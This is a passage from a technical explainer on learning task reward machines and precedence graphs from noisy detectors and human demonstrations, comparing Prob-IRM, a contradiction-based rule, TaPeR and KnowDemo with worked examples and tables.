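Even a good detector can produce many false readings if the event is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it isn't. Only two of the 108 squares have coffee machines, so when the detector reports coffee, there is a 65 per cent chance that the agent is at one.

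A learner that must fit every trace eventually fails when the detector makes errors. Suppose the agent completes c, m, o but the detector misses the coffee (c), so the software stores m, o as a success. If it has already stored m, o as unfinished, no machine can fit both traces. Otherwise, it will learn a machine that rewards m, o.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* shows the same problem with noisy rewards. In one test, an agent collected ore and sold it at fluctuating prices. The exact-fit learner from *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* kept inferring larger machines to explain the fluctuations until it ran out of time. It also timed out on a farming task. Without noise, it did as well as the first paper's method on both tasks.

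The new method still has to fit every stored trace, but only to within a known limit on the noise. If rewards vary by at most 0.1, the software accepts any machine whose expected rewards are within 0.1 of those observed. The chain uses the same transition for the final step of c, o and the final step of m, c, o, but the first earns about 0 and the second about 1. No single expected reward is within 0.1 of both, so one successful mail-first run still rules out the chain, even if such runs are rare.

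Another way to handle noisy rewards is to replay each contradictory run and average the results. This worked on the mining task, but more slowly, with 20 replays per run. It failed on the farming task, where the agent could rarely reproduce a run even five times.

Neither approach helps if the detector reports the wrong event. Events such as "mail" and "coffee" aren't close to each other the way rewards of 0.95 and 1 are, so the software has to allow for the possibility that a trace is wrong altogether.

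### Rule length plus penalties

Prob-IRM keeps the detectors' uncertainty instead of settling on one reading. From each run, it draws ten possible traces according to the probabilities of the events. It also keeps a probability for each state the machine might be in, and the agent uses these probabilities to choose its actions. The software then looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties for the examples it does not fit.

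The penalty for leaving an example unexplained grows with how often the example appears among the sampled traces. A reading caused by a rare detector error carries a small penalty, so Prob-IRM can ignore it instead of adding a transition to explain it. For the same reason, it can also ignore a valid ordering that rarely appears in the traces.

Parac and colleagues demonstrate this with perfect detectors and a task in which the agent must visit either A or B. Each transition carries a penalty of 6, and the penalties for the runs always total 10, divided among them according to how often each has occurred.

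| Runs to A | Runs to B | Score, A only | Score, B only | Score, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

After one run to each place, the penalty is 5 for leaving out B and 6 for adding a transition for it, so the software leaves it out. The correct machine never has the lowest score, because the penalty for the less frequent run can't exceed 5. As the balance of runs changes, the software may switch back and forth between two wrong machines, and it still has a wrong one when the switching stops. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely, since the number of runs needed for each switch eventually grows exponentially. By the hundredth machine, the agent would have made more than a billion runs to each place.

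If the penalties were infinite, the software would have to fit every example, and Prob-IRM would become the earlier learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. It would keep every valid order the agent had completed, along with every detector error.

On the errand, the result depends on the total of all the penalties, which Parac and colleagues call the penalty budget. In their experiment on the budget, each transition adds 2 to a machine's length and each condition on it adds 1. If events occur one at a time, the chain has a length of 9 and the two-route machine 16, so the mail-first route is worth adding only if the penalty for leaving it out is more than 7. The software assigns a third of the budget each to successful, failed and unfinished traces.

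| Penalty budget | Share of successes that must be mail-first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 200 | 10.5% |
| 3,200 (the default) | 0.7% |

The default budget seems safe unless the agent's own training changes the proportion of successes in each order. Suppose random exploration produces ten successes in each order, and the software correctly learns both routes. The agent then finds that coffee-first is shorter from its starting square and stops using mail-first. After about 1,500 successes, mail-first makes up less than 0.7 per cent of them and the chain scores better. The agent takes 32,768 steps between policy updates, so at 20 steps per errand it could reach that total before the next update.

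Prob-IRM measures how badly the machine's probabilities matched each reported outcome and relearns the machine only when the average error exceeds 0.6. If the chain gives a mail-first run a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a successful one contributes an error of 6.9. If one run in 40 is like this, the average rises by only 0.17. About one run in 12 would have to be like this to trigger relearning without other errors. Lowering the threshold would make Prob-IRM relearn more often, but in the experiments on coffee and mail, settings from 0 to 2 made little difference to the agent's performance.

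### Examples generated from the current machine

Parac and colleagues recognise that an agent that exploits one machine produces mostly near-optimal runs, so the software may stop accounting for valid but rare behaviour. The 2026 version of Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from the machine in use.

1. It lists every path from the machine's initial state to acceptance or rejection.
2. It takes every subsequence of each path, leaving out steps but never changing their order.
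3. It converts each subsequence to a trace and uses the machine to label it as successful, failed or unfinished.
4. It adds these traces to the examples, each with a quarter of the weight of a sampled trace.

For the two-route machine, this gives nine different traces. The machine labels c, m, o and m, c, o as successes and the other seven, such as c, o and m, c, as unfinished. The software repeats the procedure after each episode, so the mail-first route keeps gaining weight even if the agent never uses it again. If every errand adds ten sampled coffee-first traces and one generated copy of each route, mail-first keeps about 2.4 per cent of the weight among successes. That share is enough to preserve the route with the default budget, but not with a budget of 200.

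The remedy can only preserve orders that the machine already accepts. If the learned machine is the chain, its only path is c, m, o. No subsequence of that path has mail before coffee, so the remedy can never generate m, c, o. It also adds weight to the coffee-first order, which slightly dilutes any real mail-first run the agent later completes.

It can preserve other mistakes. If the errand required only coffee and the machine also required mail, the software would generate the valid trace c, o and label it unfinished. If the machine rewarded any visit to the office, the software would generate the trace o and label it a success. Real traces can outweigh these labels, but only if the agent produces enough of them.

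Listing every path also becomes computationally demanding for free-order tasks. With five free events and a fixed final step, the correct machine has 120 successful paths, each with 63 subsequences, or 7,560 in total before the software removes duplicates.

### Experiments with unreliable detectors

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks, using five sets of ten random maps, and on three WaterWorld tasks, using five random starts each. In the main tests, only the detector for the first required event was unreliable, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where both pick-up detectors were. A positive reading from these detectors was correct 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time.

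The experiments compared Prob-IRM with an agent given a correct handwritten machine, the exact-fit learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and a neural network with its own memory and no machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Exact-fit learner with noise | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matched the handwritten machine | Much worse than without noise | Never succeeded consistently |
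| Coffee and mail in either order, then office | Comparable to the handwritten machine | Worse still | Failed |
| A, B, C, D in order | Succeeded at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Failed to converge | Failed |
| Red, green, blue in order | Close to the handwritten machine | Much worse than without noise | Learned much more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matched the handwritten machine | Worse than without noise | Slow but eventually successful |
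| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeded at every noise level | Failed even without noise | Made no progress |

The exact-fit learner probably failed on the last task because of the test set-up. The software collected many contradictory traces before each search and added them all at once, which made the search too large to finish in time.

Two of these tasks can be completed in more than one order, but the scores do not show whether Prob-IRM learned all the valid orders. The researchers measured undiscounted reward per episode, so an agent that finished the errand in 18 steps would score the same as one that finished in 12. An agent trained on the chain could therefore get the maximum score. The researchers published the learned machines with their data, so others can check the machines for extra orders.

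A machine that differs from the task can even score higher than one that matches it. When all three relevant detectors in the coffee task were unreliable, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. Small chances of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up over an episode until the handwritten machine seemed likely to have finished. This error built up more slowly in the learned machine.

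In the penalty-budget experiment on the coffee-and-mail task, budgets of 100 and 200 gave compact machines with which agents couldn't complete the task reliably. These machines had probably lost a required step as well as adding an unnecessary ordering constraint, since a chain with only the extra constraint would still lead an agent through the whole errand. Larger budgets gave better but more variable results.

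Parac and colleagues tested the generated examples on the red, green, blue, cyan task, with detectors at 80 per cent. Agents learned substantially faster when the generated examples had a quarter of the normal weight than when they had none. This supports the claim that the examples help the software retain what it has learned. But the task has only one valid order, so the experiment does not test whether the examples preserve a rare alternative. Repeating the experiment on the coffee-and-mail task and inspecting the final machines would test this.

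The 2024 version had no generated examples, and it relearned the machine more often as noise increased, discarding the agent's policy each time. In the noisiest coffee-and-mail test, where a positive reading was right only half the time, many agents relearned near the end of training and finished with poor scores. The 2026 version relearned at a stable rate across noise levels, which Parac and colleagues attribute to collecting more traces between checks.

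Long tasks remain difficult. When each reading had an 80 per cent chance of being right, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, worse on four and very badly on five. At that accuracy, five readings are all right only a third of the time. The search for a machine also takes longer with more noise. It took less than 1 per cent of the running time on the coffee-and-mail task, but an average of 27 per cent, and as much as 75 per cent, on the four-location task at the highest noise level.

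Prob-IRM also treats repeated readings from the same square as independent evidence. In one example, an agent stays on a possible coffee square for two more steps, and its confidence that it has the coffee rises from 65 to 96 per cent, although it has learned nothing new. Prob-IRM can also leave out a required step when the floor plan makes that step unavoidable. Parac and colleagues suggest addressing this with negative examples like DeepSynth's.

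A designer could also use the list of paths to look for extra orders. For each path, the software would swap two neighbouring events and send the agent to try the new order. The chain c, m, o gives only two such tests (m, c, o and c, o, m), and the environment would report success at the end of the first. Prob-IRM's scoring already allows an infinite penalty on an example, which forces every later machine to fit it. If a person watched the mail-first run and confirmed the events, the designer could store the run with an infinite penalty, and the software would keep that order however rarely the agent used it.

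## Recovering a partial order from two to seven demonstrations: TaPeR

One confirmed mail-first run proves that coffee need not come first. *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments* (Pardowitz, Knoop et al., 2007) applies this principle to teaching household robots. The robot treats every order it has seen as required until a demonstration contradicts it. This works only if demonstrators vary their order, and many don't. *TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) also uses what each step does to the objects involved. This lets it leave an order free even if every demonstration follows it, but can also make it drop an order that the task requires.

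### Required until contradicted

Pardowitz and colleagues represent a task as a precedence graph. Each node is a step, and an arrow from one step to another means that the first must finish before the second starts. After one demonstration, the robot draws an arrow for every pair of steps in the order it saw them, which gives a chain. After each further demonstration, it keeps only the arrows that the new run also obeys:

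new arrows = old arrows ∩ arrows of the latest demonstration.

This is the smallest change that accepts the new run. If every demonstration is correct, the rule never removes an ordering constraint that the task needs. Pardowitz and colleagues wanted a cautious rule because a robot may have to do the task after a single demonstration. A user who finds the robot too rigid can demonstrate a different order.

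They tested the method by laying a table with a plate, a fork and a cup.

| Demonstration | Constraints left | Orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: plate, fork, cup | Plate, then fork, then cup | 1 |
| 3: fork, plate, cup | Plate and fork before cup | 2 |
| 4: cup, fork, plate | None | 6 |

The demonstrations showed three of the six valid orders, and the graph accepts all six. Learners that keep only demonstrated transitions generalise much less. With five free subgoals, the software of Baert and colleagues needs at least 30 demonstrations to cover every order, while the contradiction rule needs two, one order and its reverse. Two well-chosen demonstrations are enough for any task built up from parts that come in sequence and parts that can come in any order.

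The rule can still over-generalise if the task is not a partial order. Suppose a robot with one gripper has to move two cups, in either order, but must put the first down before it picks up the second. After one demonstration of each order, the only remaining constraints are that the robot must pick up each cup before putting that cup down. The graph then allows the robot to pick up both cups before putting either down. One precedence graph also cannot cover both kinds of bridge in CraftWorld.

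### From a precedence graph to an automaton

To turn a precedence graph into a task automaton, a designer makes one state for each set of steps that could be complete at some point. Each such set contains every predecessor of its members. A step is available once all its predecessors are in the set. Varricchione and colleagues use the same rule to define which actions a partial-order plan allows. The automaton gives the reward when every step is complete.

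The errand has arrows from coffee to office and from mail to office. The possible sets of completed steps are {}, {c}, {m}, {c, m} and {c, m, o}, which are the five states of the correct two-route machine. An extra arrow from coffee to mail would rule out {m}, leaving only the chain of coffee, mail, then office.

A learner that works on the graph doesn't have to search for the automaton. For five free events and a fixed final step, the automaton has 33 states, but the learner only has to decide whether each of 15 pairs of steps is ordered. It also loses the preference for chains that comes from minimising states, because each extra ordering constraint adds an arrow to the graph.

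### How long a habit survives

Suppose two steps can come in either order and demonstrators choose the order at random. The chance that all d demonstrations show the same order is 2 × (1/2)^d, which is 1 in 64 for seven demonstrations. If demonstrators choose one order 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.9^d + 0.1^d, or about 48 per cent for seven.

| Demonstrations | Free pair looks fixed, random choice | Free pair looks fixed, 90% habit |
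|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 48% |

If a task had ten free pairs and a habit this strong for each, nearly five of them on average would still have an extra order after seven demonstrations. It would take 29 demonstrations to bring the chance of an extra order below 5 per cent for a single pair.

Habits like this are common in kitchens. *Optimality and Space in Weakly Constrained Everyday Activities* (Wenzl and Schultheis, 2020) modelled people who were free to lay a table in any order. At each step, the model fetches the remaining item with the lowest score. The score depends on the distance to the item, rises by a fifth if the item is in a closed cupboard or drawer, and falls for things like placemats that belong under other items. Wenzl and Schultheis fitted the model to 19 recordings of four people in the same kitchen, whose orders varied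 little. It also predicted the order better than chance in nearly all of 16 recordings from other people's homes.

The habits therefore depend partly on the layout of the room. Seven people working in the same kitchen may produce little more variety than one person repeating the task seven times, so a designer might do better to move the cups between demonstrations than to recruit more demonstrators. The model also fitted the first set of recordings better than one that planned the whole sequence to minimise total effort. People who always take the nearest item can end up walking further overall, and software that treats a longer route as evidence of a rule could wrongly interpret the extra walking as deliberate.

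### What TaPeR adds to the observed order

TaPeR works from the recorded positions of hands and objects. A step occurs when a hand gains control of an object or lets go of it. The software first scores how consistently one step came before another. If step i came before step j in k of the n demonstrations that include both, the score is

T = 1 − I½(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

where I½ is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at one half. This is the probability that i comes first more than half the time, if every rate was equally likely beforehand. When all n demonstrations agree, it equals 1 − (1/2)^(n+1), which is 0.9375 for three.

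T is not the probability that the task requires the order. Someone with a coffee-first habit really does fetch the coffee first more than half the time, and T correctly approaches 1 as the demonstrations accumulate. TaPeR therefore keeps the full score only when it finds a physical link between the steps:

- A hand must pick up an object before putting it down. This also links picking up a cup to putting down a tray with that cup on it.
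- A hand must pick up a tool before using it to move something else, as with tongs and sausages.
- One object may show where another belongs, as a plate does for cutlery. Here the software multiplies T by the plate's relevance, which is high if the cutlery ends up in nearly the same position relative to the plate in every demonstration.

Without such a link, it multiplies T by 0.05. It then weighs each score C against the score C′ for the opposite order:

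C* = C × (2C/(C + C′) − 1)².

If the two scores are equal, C* is zero.

Suppose that three people each take the coffee in one hand and then the mail in the other.

| | Coffee before mail | Picking up the cup before putting it down |
|---|---|---|
| Score for observed order, T | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Multiplier | 0.05 | 1 |
| Combined score, C | 0.047 | 0.9375 |
| After weighing against the opposite order, C* | 0.036 | 0.93 |
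| Result with a cut-off of 0.2 | Dropped | Kept |

The software allows coffee and mail in either order, even though nobody fetched the mail first in the recordings. It would do the same with recordings from the four-square house, where nobody could have fetched the mail first, because there is no link between the two objects, whatever the route.

The result depends on how people carry things. If someone holds the cup and the mail in the same hand, the mail joins a group that already includes the cup. By TaPeR's definitions, the cup then counts as a tool for picking up the mail, so the software keeps the extra order.

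Landmarks can also cause extra ordering constraints. If the fork always goes just beside the plate, three plate-first demonstrations may be enough to keep "plate before fork". But Pardowitz and colleagues' robot learned that either object could go first, because a person can put down the fork and then line up the plate with it. An accidental rule such as "fork before spoon", which Shah and colleagues' software inferred from table settings, could survive in the same way.

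To build the graph, the software lowers the score of a direct arrow between two steps if a strong path already connects them through other steps. It removes arrows that score below 0.2 and then breaks any cycles. If several arrows in a cycle are about equally weak, it cuts all of them rather than choosing one arbitrarily. It also removes arrows much weaker than the strongest one into the same step, and repeats the process until the graph stops changing. Finally, it deletes any direct arrow that is redundant because a path of arrows at least as strong connects the same two steps.

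### Varied and biased demonstrations

Röfer and colleagues needed recordings of object positions, so they used HANDSOME, a dataset from *Exploiting Information Theory for Intuitive Robot Programming of Manual Activities* (2024). That work recorded ten people with markers on their hands and on the objects. Its method turned a single demonstration into a robot plan, so it had little need for alternative orders. The dataset has 16 tasks with 25 demonstrations each. No task has more than four steps, and the recordings of some tasks vary too little to show that the order is free.

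Röfer and colleagues added eight longer tasks, with an average of 9.6 steps and a maximum of 14. In one, a person makes three coffees in any order and then delivers them together on a tray. In another, the person moves muffin cups onto a baking tray, into the oven, onto a second tray and then to a delivery point. The demonstrators deliberately varied the order of their steps. To imitate people's habit of repeating similar orders, the researchers also drew samples that favoured such demonstrations.

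For every test, they drew between two and seven demonstrations of a task, built a graph and compared its arrows with those of the correct graph. They scored the match with F1. With seven demonstrations, the results were:

| Demonstrations | TaPeR | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, varied orders | 0.95 | Higher |
| Long tasks, biased orders | 0.92 | 0.82 |

TaPeR outperformed the contradiction rule when given only two or three varied demonstrations of the long tasks. With more demonstrations, the contradiction rule did better and gave more consistent results. It never outperformed TaPeR on the short HANDSOME tasks, where TaPeR scored 0.99.

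The contradiction rule does better on varied data because it drops an ordering after a single valid exception, while TaPeR weighs that exception against the other demonstrations. If a plate goes down before a fork in six demonstrations out of seven, T is 0.965. If the plate also counts as fully relevant, C* is at least 0.83, so TaPeR may keep an order that the seventh demonstration has shown to be unnecessary. Röfer and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes less use of contradictions. They tried replacing T with the rule's yes-or-no result, but this improved performance very little at best and significantly worsened it when the demonstrations were biased.

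Dropping a constraint after a single contradiction is risky if the software confuses two steps. Demonstrators pick up muffin cups several times, for instance, and the software must match each pick-up across recordings. If a mistake reverses a required pair in 5 per cent of demonstrations, the contradiction rule will drop that constraint in 30 per cent of samples of seven. The software then rewards invalid orders, and no later demonstration can restore the constraint.

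Röfer and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping similar steps. At a 30 per cent chance of a swap, TaPeR lost 0.07 on the long tasks with varied orders, and the contradiction rule lost 0.20. With biased orders, they lost 0.06 and 0.14 respectively. Pardowitz and colleagues had tried to prevent such mistakes by comparing the conditions before and after each step and by having users describe aloud what they were doing, which made the matches more reliable.

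An F1 score does not show whether a learned graph is too narrow or too broad. If the correct graph has ten arrows, a graph missing one and a graph with one extra both score about 0.95. The score also does not reflect how much harm an error does. For the errand, the chain gets one of its two arrows right and scores 0.5, although every errand it rewards is valid. A graph that omits "coffee before office" scores 0.67, although it would reward an agent that brought only the mail to the office and picked up the coffee afterwards. A designer choosing between learners should therefore also count the invalid orders each one accepts and the valid orders it rejects.

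### Which parts of TaPeR matter

Röfer and colleagues compared versions of TaPeR with a version that used only the observed order. "Handling links" connect picking up, using and putting down objects, and "placement links" are based on landmarks. The table shows the change in F1 with seven demonstrations.

| Dataset | Handling links only | Placement links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, varied orders | −1.7% | −1.4% | +3.5% |
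| Long tasks, biased orders | −0.9% | +3.0% | +13.3% |
| Short tasks | +2.1% | +3.5% | +8.1% |

Using only one kind of link can make the graph worse, because the arrows that kind doesn't apply to keep their full scores and look stronger than they should. Handling links lower the scores of arrows that start from a pick-up, and placement links lower those that start from a put-down. Using both kinds helps most with biased demonstrations, where the observed order is least informative.

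The clean-up steps also affect F1. On the long tasks with varied orders, removing weak arrows and breaking cycles gave an F1 of 0.81, and the full procedure raised it to 0.95. Some of that gain came from deleting arrows that a longer path already implied, which makes a graph look more like the correct one but does not change which orders its automaton accepts.

Röfer and colleagues also ran three of the tasks on a real robot arm. The arm moved a coffee cup through three stations in a fixed order, took a cube representing a shopping bag to three shops in any order, and moved three cups to a coffee machine and then to a tray, before pushing the tray to its destination. The graphs produced several sensible orders for the tasks that allowed them. But the robot's simple controller was sensitive to the objects' positions, and the trials were a demonstration without a measured success rate.

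### Rules that leave no physical trace

The multiplier that lets coffee and mail come in either order also removes real constraints that have no visible physical basis. Suppose a cook must plate the salad before handling raw chicken, to avoid contamination. The two foods share no tool, and neither shows where the other belongs. Even if a thousand demonstrations put the salad first, the score can't exceed 0.05, so TaPeR drops the constraint and the resulting automaton rewards the unsafe order. The contradiction rule would keep the constraint from the first demonstration onward, as long as no demonstration violated it.

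Changing the multiplier doesn't solve the problem. At 0.3, the salad rule would pass the cut-off after three unanimous demonstrations, but so would the coffee-first habit, because both pairs get the same score from the recordings. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the task.

A designer can find the cases worth asking about by running both methods. Any pair of steps that the contradiction rule orders and TaPeR leaves free is either a habit or a rule with no physical sign. For the errand, the designer would only need to ask whether coffee has to come before mail. If TaPeR keeps an order that the contradiction rule has dropped, the designer should check whether the software correctly matched the steps in the demonstration that broke it. Röfer and colleagues suggest that later versions could ask people about the parts of a graph that seem unlikely given the data.

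### Generating the missing demonstrations

Software can also produce alternative orders itself. *KnowDemo* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated robot demonstrations from one video of a person doing a task. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, divides the video into subtasks and infers what each one needs and achieves. The software stores the order in the video only as a reference. It requires one subtask to precede another only if the first produces a state that the second needs, much as a partial-order planner does.

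For each permitted combination of subtask order and way of handling the objects, a motion planner then looks for a collision-free path, and a simulator runs the whole task. The software saves the run only if every subtask and the final goal meet the inferred conditions.

In one task, a robot puts an orange and a banana on a plate. A version that copied the video produced one order, and KnowDemo produced both. In a drawer task, KnowDemo added a way to close the drawer by pushing the front panel instead of holding the handle. It found no other way to close a microwave door.

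Gao and colleagues used the simulated runs to train policies for a real robot arm. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the fruit, 10 of 20 with the drawer and 14 of 20 with the microwave. The same fruit policy succeeded with both orders. Baert and colleagues' robot had settled on one path, so training on varied examples may help preserve flexibility.

Generated runs could also supply the exceptions that the contradiction rule needs. One recorded orange-first run and one generated banana-first run would be enough to remove the ordering constraint between the two fruits. But the banana-first run exists only because the vision-language model had already inferred that the order didn't matter. If that inference is wrong, the contradiction rule will delete a real constraint and never restore it. The 200 simulated fruit demonstrations likewise all depend on one video and one set of inferred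 conditions, so they aren't independent evidence about the order.

The simulator can confirm that the robot can carry out an order and that the inferred conditions hold, but Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot establish whether those conditions capture the intended task. The conditions cover things like containment, placement, orientation and whether the gripper has let go. None covers contamination, so a run that handled the chicken before the salad could pass every check.

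Approval has to come from a source with correct information about the task, such as a person, a written rule or an environment that reports true success. A person doesn't need to watch all 200 runs. For the fruit task, asking once whether the banana may go first is enough. For a longer task, the person should see one complete run for each new order that the designer wants to accept as evidence, because two swaps that are each harmless alone may be harmful together.
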